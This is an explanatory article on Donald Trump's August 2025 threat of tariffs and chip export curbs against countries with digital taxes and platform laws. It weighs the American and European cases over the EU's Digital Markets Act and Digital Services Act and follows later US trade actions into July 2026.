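# Trump's August 2025 threat of tariffs and chip curbs over foreign digital rules

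## What Trump threatened and which laws were in view

On 25 August 2025, US President Donald Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate digital services in ways he considered unfair to American technology companies. In a post on his social network, Truth Social, he said that unless they removed these measures, he would impose extra tariffs on their goods and restrict exports of American technology and chips. Trump named no country, but the Associated Press (2025) reported that people took the post as a threat against the European Union (EU) because it has a large body of law on companies such as Google, Apple and Meta. Several European countries, including Britain, also tax those companies' revenue.

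The dispute over digital taxes dates from Trump's first term. The mention of chips was newer, and it made the threat relevant to artificial intelligence, since companies train and run AI systems on advanced American chips. The EU also has a law on AI, but it is not clear whether Trump meant that law too.

### The post

Trump began by promising to stand up to countries that "attack our incredible American Tech Companies". He claimed that governments had designed all "Digital Taxes, Digital Services Legislation, and Digital Markets Regulations" to hurt American technology, and complained that these measures entirely exempted China's largest technology companies.

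Trump put on notice "all Countries with Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. He said that "unless these discriminatory actions are removed", he would impose "substantial additional Tariffs" on those countries' exports and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips".

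Taken literally, this is a demand for removal. Trump did not say that countries could avoid the penalties by amending a law or enforcing it more gently. It is also unclear which laws he wanted removed. "These discriminatory actions" might mean every digital rule, in which case he was threatening almost every country with a law on online business. Or it might mean only the rules that discriminate against American companies, in which case someone in Washington would have to decide which those were, because Trump gave no test.

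No single government in the EU could meet the whole demand, because digital taxes are national while the main platform laws are made at EU level. France could repeal its digital tax but not EU platform law, and if the EU's institutions rewrote that law, the French tax would remain.

Trump also gave no tariff rate, cited no legal basis, and set no deadline beyond insisting that the measures end "NOW". The legal basis matters because a president needs authority from Congress to impose a tariff, and the procedure depends on which authority he uses. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, for example, allows tariffs only after an investigation finds a foreign practice unfair. Export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad, fall under a separate system. The post itself did not change any tariffs or licensing rules.

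### The taxes and laws at issue

A digital services tax (DST) is a national tax on the local revenue, not the profit, of large online companies. Governments that have one usually defend it as a stopgap. The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025) explains that international rules generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only where they relate to physical activity inside its borders, while a search engine or social network can earn a great deal from a country's users with little physical presence there. Britain says it will drop its tax once countries agree on a new way to share taxing rights. Meanwhile, revenue from the tax has grown from £380 million in 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25.

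France's digital tax, for example, has a rate of 3%, and on 27 October 2026 French deputies rejected two amendments that would have raised it to 15% (Musset, 2026, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*). The tax applies to companies whose revenue from certain digital activities exceeds €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France, according to an earlier amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

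Suppose Bazario, an online marketplace, earns €2 billion a year worldwide from taxable services, €200 million of it in France. It passes both thresholds, so it owes 3% of €200 million, or €6 million. If Bazario made a profit of €20 million in France, the tax would equal 30% of that profit. If it made a loss, it would still owe €6 million. A rival with the same €200 million in France but only €600 million worldwide would owe nothing.

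The British version is milder. The rate was 2% as of the November 2025 review. The first £25 million of British revenue is exempt, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax* (2020). With the same figures in pounds, Bazario would pay 2% of £175 million, or £3.5 million. Companies with very thin margins can choose an alternative calculation that lowers their tax.

The other measures are EU laws that regulate conduct. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how online platforms must handle illegal content and other risks. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal material and give reasons when they take a post down. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the wider dangers they create, for example to children or elections, and pay for outside audits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

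The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for the largest platforms. It applies to "gatekeepers", and the Commission presumes that a company is one if it meets these thresholds:

- annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one
- the same core service (a search engine, app store or social network, say) in at least three member states
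- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, in each of the last three financial years

For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a competitor's in search results, and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. Butler's *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* listed six gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission had added a seventh, Booking, in 2024. The complaint about discrimination arises because most of them are American. But ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is Chinese, so the DMA at least does not give China's technology giants the complete pass Trump described.

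The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, meaning those used where errors can harm people's health, safety or rights. Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. The duties begin in stages, and the original timetable ran as follows.

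| Date | What was to begin |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring; Commission power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |

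When Trump wrote his post, the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models had been in effect for three weeks, and its main rules for high-risk systems were not due to apply for nearly another year.

### The months before the threat

Much of the August message was already American policy. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (White House, 2025). He told the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that negotiates trade agreements and runs trade investigations, to decide whether to reopen Section 301 cases from 2019 and 2020 on the digital taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. He also asked officials to examine whether European and British practices pushed American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech.

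In February, Trump had threatened tariffs and unspecified "other responsive actions", but had not mentioned export restrictions. The chip curbs were the main addition in August. The tariff threat also followed a recent success. In June, Canada had dropped its digital tax after Trump suspended trade talks.

Trump had only just made a trade deal with the EU. He and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced it on 27 July 2025 at his golf course in Turnberry, Scotland. It caps US tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. The two sides set out the details on 21 August, four days before the post, in the Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The German Marshall Fund (2025), a transatlantic think tank, pointed out that the framework is not legally binding.

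The joint statement contains little on digital rules. Both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining "unjustified". The specific promises under that heading are minor. The EU will not introduce network usage fees, which would charge content companies for the traffic they send over telecoms networks, and neither side will put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The Commission then issued a fact sheet insisting that changes to the DMA and DSA "were not on the table", according to The Star's *Trump vows export curbs, tariffs in digital tax reprisal*, a Bloomberg report. An American negotiator could still read the clause on trade barriers as a commitment to revisit those laws, and a European one could disagree. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) described the clause as putting off the problem, which seems right, though the delay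 was short.

In the same joint statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for computing centres in Europe, though the text gives no date or named buyer. The EU also planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones so that chips would not leak to "destinations of concern", and the United States would then try to make the exports easier. Four days later, Trump threatened to restrict exports of the same kind of product. Doing so against the EU would have blocked sales that his own government had just announced, at a cost to American chipmakers. That is some reason to read the chip threat as leverage more than as a plan. But the administration had shown that same month that it was willing to bargain with chip licences, by letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

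Pressure over the DSA was building separately. In August the State Department told its diplomats to push for the law's repeal or amendment. Then, on the day of the post, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump administration weighs sanctions on officials implementing EU tech law, sources say* (2025) cited two unnamed sources on a plan to punish EU or national officials who enforce the DSA. Visa restrictions were the likely form, and senior officials had yet to decide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Weighs Sanctions Over EU Tech Law* (2025), a summary of the story from early that afternoon in Washington. Trump posted that evening. (In December 2025 the administration did impose visa bans, on the former commissioner Thierry Breton and several activists.)

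Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, visited Trump at the White House late in the week before the post. Bloomberg first reported the visit, and NDTV carried the story as *Mark Zuckerberg Pressed Donald Trump On Digital Taxes Before Tariff Vow* (2025). One person familiar with the conversation told Bloomberg that the two men discussed digital services taxes. They also talked about AI, including Meta's large data centre in Louisiana, and about what both regard as regulatory overreach in Europe. Meta confirmed the visit but said it concerned domestic infrastructure and "advancing American tech leadership abroad". A White House spokesman replied that Trump had opposed digital taxes "repeatedly and consistently".

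Good evidence shows that the meeting took place, and anonymous sources say that digital taxes came up. No one quoted in the report said that Zuckerberg asked for the threat or that Trump made it because of him, and the order of events cannot show that either. Trump had committed to tariffs over digital taxes six months earlier, so the visit can hardly explain the policy. It might explain the timing, but the unresolved clause in the joint statement and the State Department's campaign against the DSA could explain that just as well.

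### Was the AI Act a target?

The case that Trump had the AI Act in view rests mostly on his broad wording. "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations" could easily cover a law on AI. The timing also fits, since the Act's duties for general-purpose models had just begun and American companies were divided over them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to follow the accompanying voluntary code of practice, while Meta had refused, as the German Marshall Fund noted that month. Zuckerberg had also just talked to Trump about both AI and European regulation, although Bloomberg's account doesn't connect the two or mention the AI Act.

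However, Trump's list includes "Digital Services Legislation" and "Digital Markets Regulations", which match the names of the DSA and the DMA almost word for word, and nothing in the post matches the AI Act. Trump did not mention AI in the February memorandum either. The joint statement mentions AI only in describing chips for the EU to buy.

The Washington Examiner, the Associated Press and Butler at Euronews all linked the threat to the DSA and DMA, while the Bloomberg report in The Star concentrated on digital taxes. None of them mentioned the AI Act. The exception was *EU defends sovereign right to regulate tech against Trump's latest tariff threat*, by Butler's colleagues Liboreiro and Corlin, which named the AI Act alongside the DSA and DMA as laws on which the Commission had refused to make concessions during the trade talks. This suggests that the Commission saw the three laws as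 one package, but the article did not report that Trump had asked for changes to the AI Act or had it in mind on 25 August.

The absence of the AI Act from a few quick news stories is weak evidence that Trump wasn't targeting it, since a reporter on deadline may name two laws and stop. It is stronger evidence that Trump himself could have named AI rules in February and again in August, but named other things both times. His post was worded broadly enough that American officials could later have invoked it against the AI Act, but the evidence from August 2025 does not show that the Act was one of the laws he was aiming at.

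## The American and European cases

Trump's main complaint was that foreign digital rules discriminate against American companies. But a rule can fall mostly on American companies because they are the largest in the market, without treating them worse than comparable companies from elsewhere. The EU's Digital Markets Act does fall mostly on American companies, and the disagreement is about whether it also treats them worse.

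### The American case against the DMA

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sets out the argument in full in its June 2026 report, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*. ITIF would prefer a negotiated change to the DMA, with a Section 301 investigation as a last resort.

ITIF first notes that five of the seven gatekeepers are American, as are 21 of the 23 services the Commission has designated. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists them as follows.

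| Gatekeeper | Designated services | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Google Search, Maps, Play and Shopping; YouTube; Android; Chrome; advertising | 8 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, advertising | 5 |
| Apple | App Store, iOS, iPadOS, Safari | 4 |
| Amazon | Marketplace, advertising | 2 |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Windows | 2 |
| Booking | Booking.com | 1 |
| ByteDance | TikTok | 1 |

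If anything, ITIF undercounts the American gatekeepers. It treats Booking as European because Booking.com is based in Amsterdam, but the parent company, Booking Holdings, is American and trades on Nasdaq. By ownership, ByteDance is the only gatekeeper that isn't American.

ITIF concedes that the DMA names no American company, but argues that lawmakers set the thresholds to catch American companies and spare European ones. Its main evidence comes from Andreas Schwab, the German politician who steered the law through the European Parliament. Schwab said the law should focus on "the top five" companies and should not include a European one just to "appease the U.S." By ITIF's account, his committee report also favoured thresholds that would cover American firms and exclude most European competitors.

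Another objection is that the thresholds measure size, not market power. The Commission can designate a company without proving dominance in any market, whereas Britain's digital competition law requires regulators to show "substantial and entrenched market power" first. So a European company can lead its market and still be too small for the DMA. Allegro, for example, is much bigger than Amazon in Polish online shopping, but only Amazon has to follow the DMA there. This is a better argument than the headcount because it identifies a European company that is not subject to rules that bind a weaker American rival.

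The penalties are also heavier for global companies, because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. Suppose two gatekeepers each have €10 billion in annual EU revenue, and one of them has another €90 billion from elsewhere. For the same offence, the maximum fine is €1 billion for the purely European company and €10 billion for the global one, equal to all of its EU revenue. Japan's law on smartphone software, by contrast, bases fines on revenue in Japan.

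To act under Section 301, American officials would also have to show that the DMA burdens US commerce. ITIF cites an industry estimate that compliance costs each American gatekeeper about $200 million a year, and reports that Meta had spent more than 590,000 working hours on it by March 2024. It also cites a study that puts the five companies' lost revenue from platforms, subscriptions and cloud services at between $8.2 billion and $18.1 billion a year. Even if these estimates are right, they show that the DMA is expensive, not that it discriminates against anyone.

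European companies operate freely in the United States. ITIF profiles 12 of them, including SAP, Siemens and Spotify, and puts their American revenue at more than $129 billion a year, although the total includes some sales elsewhere in the Americas. The USTR has published a similar list of nine companies. This is a complaint about reciprocity, but the United States has no equivalent of the DMA for any company, European or American.

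ITIF also worries about other countries imitating the DMA. Britain and Japan have passed digital competition laws, and Brazil, South Korea and Australia are considering them. An American company that adapts to the DMA may therefore have to adapt again to different requirements in each country.

These concerns go beyond Trump and his party. The Democratic senator Ron Wyden, the Republican Mike Crapo and 30 colleagues wrote to President Biden to ask for fair treatment of American digital companies abroad.

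### The objection that the DSA restricts speech

American officials object to the Digital Services Act chiefly over censorship. American companies run 14 of the 24 largest platforms and search engines under that law, according to an ITIF count in the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*, so the imbalance is smaller.

The argument is roughly that the largest platforms must reduce wider risks, including disinformation, much of which is legal, and that a company facing a heavy fine for removing too little has a reason to remove too much. If it applies the same moderation rules everywhere, Americans lose access to the removed posts too.

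According to the German Marshall Fund, the State Department instructed diplomats in August 2025 to seek a narrower definition of illegal content, the revision or removal of the EU's disinformation code, and lower fines. It also told them to ask that platforms no longer have to respond to "trusted flaggers", the bodies that EU governments choose to report illegal content.

The Commission called the charge of censorship "completely unfounded". Its spokesman Thomas Régnier told Liboreiro and Corlin that platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions in the EU on their own initiative, under their own terms and conditions. The DSA also lets users challenge removals, and the Commission said TikTok and Meta had reversed 35% of contested takedowns (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Officials Warn of Trade Fallout Over Trump’s Tech Tariff Threat*).

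The 99% figure doesn't rule out pressure from the DSA, because a platform might tighten its own terms to avoid trouble with the Commission, and the resulting removals would still count as its own decisions. The reversals show that appeals can work, but also that platforms had wrongly removed many posts. Neither number measures how many lawful posts platforms removed because of the DSA.

The Commission's only DSA fine on an American company by July 2026 had little to do with removing posts. On 5 December 2025, it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for three breaches. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, explains that the Commission found X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts X had certified. The other breaches concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The DSA could still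 put quieter pressure on moderation, since a company may change its rules to avoid a case. But a law can restrict speech without discriminating by nationality, so even a sound free-speech objection wouldn't support Trump's central charge of discrimination.

### The European case

The EU's basic answer is that its laws treat all companies equally, "irrespective of their place of establishment". A Chinese or German company that passed the DMA's thresholds would have the same duties as Google. Some European companies already have the same duties as Google under the DSA. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, is in that law's strictest tier and lost a court challenge to this classification in September 2025.

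Europeans also point out that the directly elected European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted both laws in 2022. This is a good reply to a foreign president who demands their removal, but it doesn't answer the charge of discrimination, since elected lawmakers can still discriminate.

Besides collecting fines, the DMA was meant to set rules that applied before damage was done, because EU competition cases against technology companies took years. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) concluded that the law was working and did not need revision. It found, among other things, that more than 40 companies, mostly small or medium-sized, had used the new rights to move data between services, and that rival app stores had appeared. The Commission was judging its own work, so its verdict deserves some caution. American developers can use these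 rights too, so a games company in California that wants to sell to Europeans outside Apple's App Store benefits as much as one in Stockholm.

The US government has pursued the same companies, which is perhaps the most awkward fact for the American side. Scott (2025) noted in *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook* that the EU's competition cases mirror lawsuits by the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission. American authorities have sued over Google's search and advertising businesses, Apple's treatment of smartphone apps and Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. One ruling required Google to share some search data with competitors, a duty similar to one in the DMA.

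So concern about these companies' power isn't just European protectionism, but the American cases don't justify the DMA's method. In an American monopoly case, the government has to prove in court that the company has monopoly power and abused it. Under the DMA, a company that passes the thresholds must follow a list of rules unless it can show that it isn't a gateway between businesses and customers.

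### Does the DMA treat American companies worse?

One way to find out is to look for a foreign service that the DMA doesn't cover but that is comparable to an American one it does. There is no obvious example in social media and video, where the law covers TikTok as well as Instagram and YouTube. ITIF suggests Spotify, a Swedish company with 751 million users worldwide, but subscription music streaming isn't one of the types of service the DMA applies to. Apple Music, Spotify's American competitor, isn't designated either. Apple has duties under the DMA that Spotify doesn't because it also runs the app store through which Spotify reaches iPhone users.

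Allegro is a better example for the American side, but whether it proves discrimination depends on how companies are compared. If the test is dominance in a particular market, Allegro resembles Amazon in Poland and is treated leniently. The difference in treatment is reasonable if the test is being a gateway for tens of millions of people across several countries, because Allegro is much smaller by that measure. The EU chose this second test, which is quick to apply but misses strong national companies.

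Japan's smartphone law applies only to Apple and Google, both American companies. Yet ITIF does not consider it discriminatory in the way it considers the DMA to be, because the Japanese law addresses a single industry and requires some evidence of market power. By that standard, whether a law discriminates depends on whether lawmakers had a good reason for choosing which companies to cover, not on the proportion that are American.

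Schwab's remarks show that an influential legislator was content for the law to leave European companies out. But he could not set the thresholds alone, and the "top five" were also the largest companies, so a law about very large platforms might be expected to start with them.

The Commission's enforcement of the DMA gives mixed evidence. By April 2026 it had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, all against Alphabet, Apple or Meta. Two ended in fines, announced on 23 April 2025, four months before Trump's threat. According to the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Apple had not let app developers freely tell customers about offers outside the App Store. Meta had not given users the choice of a service that used less of their personal data, as Munch (2025) also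 records in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. The Commission closed another Apple case without a fine after Apple made changes, and the other four were still open.

The Commission opened no such proceedings against ByteDance or Booking, but it also opened none against Amazon or Microsoft, so nationality is not a good guide to which companies it pursued.

The Commission also has some discretion over whom to designate. In 2023 it left out two American services, Gmail and Outlook.com, and Samsung's browser, even though all three passed the thresholds, because their owners persuaded it that they were not important gateways, according to Engineers Ireland's *European Commission designates six gatekeepers*. But in November 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which do not meet the numerical thresholds,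 as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* explains. It has since told both companies that its preliminary view is that the services should be designated, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*.

An American official could fairly complain that the neutral numbers seem to matter less when they would exempt an American company. The Commission could reply that Europe has no cloud provider of similar size to investigate. ITIF itself estimates that Europe relies on American technology for roughly 90% of its cloud infrastructure.

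This supports a narrower charge than Trump's. The DMA leaves out some companies that are strong in their own markets, and at least one of the main people who wrote it didn't mind if those companies were European. There is no good evidence here that Europe designed its digital rules as a whole to harm Americans.

### Did Chinese companies get "a complete pass"?

Trump's claim that European digital rules spare Chinese companies was wrong when he made it, and has become more so since. The Commission had already applied the DMA to TikTok. It had also been investigating Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, under the DSA since October 2024, and had reached a preliminary finding against it in July 2025.

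Trump could have made the narrower claim that the Commission had fined only American companies under the two laws. That was true until May 2026. These are the DMA fines up to the April 2026 review and the DSA fines up to July 2026.

| Date | Company | Home country | Law | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 April 2025 | Apple | United States | DMA | €500 million |
| 23 April 2025 | Meta | United States | DMA | €200 million |
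| 5 December 2025 | X | United States | DSA | €120 million |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | China | DSA | €200 million |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | China | DSA | €550 million |

The Temu case concerned illegal products. Testers working for the European Commission bought goods on the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping, with little evidence about its own site.

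The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes similar failures, along with a failure to take effective measures against illegal goods. The fine was the largest yet under the DSA (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). AliExpress called it disproportionate and planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). The fine brought the total for Chinese companies to €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines.

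More cases may follow. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes a second case against Temu, and the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok in November. The Commission has also made a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

The Commission began investigating both Temu and AliExpress before Trump's threat, so the timing gives little support to the idea that it turned to Chinese companies in response to him. He might still have affected the size or timing of the fines, but no public evidence shows that he did.

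Chinese companies do receive lighter treatment in one respect. Amazon's marketplace is on the DMA list and so has duties that its large Chinese competitors AliExpress and Temu do not, although AliExpress had 193 million European users in 2025, more than four times the DMA's minimum. A likely reason is that the threshold for business users counts only those established in the EU, and many sellers on AliExpress are in China. Counting only EU businesses makes some sense if the aim is to protect European businesses that depend on a platform.

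### How Europeans responded in August 2025

Almost no senior EU officials proposed giving Trump what he had asked for. They argued about whether to act against the United States, and how.

The Commission wanted to preserve the Turnberry deal. The day after Trump's post, its chief spokeswoman, Paula Pinho, asserted a "sovereign right" to regulate. She also called trade and digital rules "separate questions" and dismissed talk of further American measures as "merely speculative". This position let the Commission defend the laws without endangering the 15% tariff cap, but it relied on Trump accepting the separation, which his post had just rejected.

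Two European commissioners went further within days. Stéphane Séjourné, the industry commissioner, told reporters on 27 August that the trade deal "will have to be reviewed" if American pressure continued. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told the *Financial Times* on 29 August that the EU must be ready to rethink its trade relationship with Washington. Both warnings were conditional, and neither called for immediate countermeasures.

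Jahangir reported that French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to consider measures aimed at the American digital sector, and that he pointed to Europe's deficit in services trade with the United States.

*US threats to EU digital sovereignty unacceptable* (Martens-Preiss, 2025) shows some differences within Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament. Karin Karlsbro, from Sweden, stressed that both sides must uphold the trade deal, while Marie-Pierre Vedrenne, from France, called the threat "economic aggression" and wanted the EU to activate its Anti-Coercion Instrument at once. The group insisted that the laws would stay but was willing to discuss fair procedure and transparency in enforcement with American officials. On 2 September, more than 50 civil society groups urged Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to resist American demands.

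### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument is a 2023 EU law that allows countermeasures when another country uses trade pressure to force a policy change. It covers threats as well as actions, so Trump's post closely fits the basic definition.

The procedure has several stages:

1. The Commission examines the case, either on its own initiative or after a substantiated request. This should normally take no more than four months.
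2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member states' governments sit, to confirm this. The Council has about eight to ten weeks. It decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single country has a veto.
3. The Commission then tries to get the other country to stop, through talks, mediation or international adjudication.
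4. If that fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures, normally within six months of the Council's decision. It must first consult a committee of member states, which can block the measures by qualified majority.
5. The Commission suspends or ends the measures when the coercion stops.

If the Commission had started on 1 September 2025 and every step had taken the full time allowed, countermeasures might not have come until September 2026. Officials could have moved faster, but this tool is not suited to answering a social media threat within a week.

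The possible countermeasures are unusually broad. Besides tariffs, the EU can restrict trade in services, foreign investment, access to public contracts and the protection of intellectual property. That breadth is the main argument for using the instrument against the United States. In 2024 the US ran a $235.9 billion deficit with the EU in goods but an $88.6 billion surplus in services, according to Scott. Europe therefore has more to lose in a dispute over goods, while American technology companies would be more exposed in one over services.

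Supporters could also argue that the EU's restraint had not worked. *Donald Trump's latest tariff threat* quotes Tobias Gehrke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying that "appeasement has barely lasted a week". Gehrke thought the EU had leverage but had not dared to use it.

Von der Leyen had made the opposing argument in a newspaper article the weekend before Trump's post. She warned that retaliation could start a costly trade war that would leave the higher US tariffs in place. Europe's reliance on American cloud services increases the danger, because restricting them would also hurt the European companies that use them. Trump had also raised the possibility of withholding chips.

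Countermeasures also faced legal difficulties. They must be proportionate to the injury, and an unfulfilled threat against unnamed countries had caused little measurable injury. The Commission must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, so the argument about discrimination would have come up again.

It was less clear whether EU governments would unite. During the trade talks, they had lobbied for their own industries and weakened the Commission's negotiating position. Scott expected less division over technology, where only Ireland and Luxembourg, home to many American companies' European headquarters, had an obvious reason to object. That may be too optimistic, because the United States could respond with tariffs on German cars or French wine, which would give those governments a reason to object too.

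These objections count heavily against immediate countermeasures but less against opening an examination, which would have imposed no costs on American companies and would not have committed the EU to further action. But Trump might have treated even an examination as a breach of the trade deal, and the Commission chose not to take that risk in the autumn.

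## Whether the tariffs and chip curbs were carried out

By early December 2026, the United States did not appear to have imposed a tariff on the EU because of its digital rules. It was charging tariffs on most European goods, but for other stated reasons. There is also no good evidence that it restricted chip exports to any country over a digital tax or law. It came closest to carrying out Trump's threat with a 25% tariff on Brazil, where digital trade was one of several US complaints.

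The most practical form of American pressure on Europe was the existing steel tariff. American officials made lower steel duties conditional on softer digital rules. Using this tariff required no investigation or new legal authority.

### The legal routes to a tariff

When Trump made his threat, he could impose a tariff within days and without an investigation by relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies. That changed in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled his emergency tariffs unlawful in *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

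The administration replaced them with a stopgap 10% tariff on imports from around the world, under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It ran from 24 February to 23 July 2026, according to *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), a survey by the law firm Covington. Section 122 caps the tariff rate at 15%. The tariffs can last only 150 days unless Congress extends them, according to California Insider's *Trump Admin Launches Trade Probes Targeting China, EU, Other Countries*.

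Section 301 has no fixed maximum rate and can support a tariff for years, but it requires a procedure:

1. **Initiation.** The USTR opens a case after a petition or on its own initiative, with advice from a committee of government agencies, and publishes a notice that defines the scope.
2. **Consultations.** It asks the foreign government for talks.
3. **Comments and hearing.** Companies and other interested parties send in evidence and can ask to testify.
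4. **Determination.** The USTR decides whether the foreign practice meets the legal test.
5. **Action.** It proposes a response, usually takes more comments, and then imposes tariffs or other measures. It must review them every four years.

The legal test under Section 301 is easier to meet than Trump's rhetoric might suggest. A practice can qualify if it burdens US commerce and is either "unreasonable" or "discriminatory", according to JD Supra's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations Of 16 US Trade Partners* (2026). American officials might therefore call the DMA unreasonable and impose a tariff even if they could not show that it discriminates.

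The procedure can also move quickly. The Brazilian case took a year, but in a 2026 case on forced labour the USTR reached its determination 82 days after opening the investigation. The resulting tariffs began 134 days after the investigation opened.

### Threats from September 2025 to June 2026

Trump had a chance to act on the threat within two weeks of his post. In early September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion (about $3.5 billion) for favouring its own online advertising technology over competitors'. This was a conventional antitrust case, not a DMA case. The Hill, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had held the fine back for a few days after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised questions while the EU was waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on cars.

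On 5 September Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 investigation (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). He had not followed through by May 2026, when the official list in USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* still had no case on the EU's fines or platform laws. The list did include the 2019 and 2020 cases on digital taxes in 11 jurisdictions. The United States had suspended its retaliation in those cases to allow international tax talks, but ITIF (2026) complained that the talks had yet to produce results.

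In November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that they should change their digital rules if they wanted lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium. This was a substantial offer, because the 50% steel tariff had cut European steel exports to the United States by more than a third, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Trump's Tariffs Hammer European Steel Exports*.

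The next month, the USTR threatened European service companies in a social media post that named nine: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral AI, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. It warned that US law allowed "fees or restrictions on foreign services", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A fee on Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, might raise its prices for American customers, or the company might absorb the cost. But the USTR named Mistral as a possible target for retaliation, which does not show that the agency was objecting to the AI Act.

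An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the administration was preparing a Section 301 investigation. In March 2026, U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer still described cases on digital taxes and the treatment of American technology companies as future actions.

By April, Greer was emphasising talks. The Korea Times (2026) reported that he told a congressional committee he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia. According to ITIF, he also said American officials were discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". But that same month, Trump threatened Britain with new tariffs over its digital services tax.

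On 15 June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France scrapped its digital tax. On 26 June he extended the threat to any European country that went ahead with a new digital tax. Baker Botts' *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026) quotes him as saying that the 100% tariff would be "immediately imposed" and would "supersede Trade Deals", whether or not they had been signed.

It is hard to see how he could have done this legally. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15%, and a new Section 301 case takes months. The American Pet Products Association's newsletter *Trade Tariff Update 34* (2026) also found it unclear what authority he could use. France has kept its tax, and Covington's August list of Section 301 tariffs in force includes no 100% tariff on French wine.

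### The investigation Trump announced in July 2026

On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, more than its earlier DMA fines on Apple and Meta combined. It found that Google favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its Play store. Google had 60 days to comply or face further penalties, according to 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

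Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, blamed the fine on "a small group of self-serving complainants". He said the DMA was forcing the company to remove search features that Europeans liked, such as instant hotel prices.

Greer responded the same day. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union* (2026), he said he was trying to resolve American concerns through talks, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". He also objected to two recent DMA measures on Google's Android and search services. Earlier that week, American lawmakers had urged Trump to open a Section 301 case on the DMA and DSA, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026).

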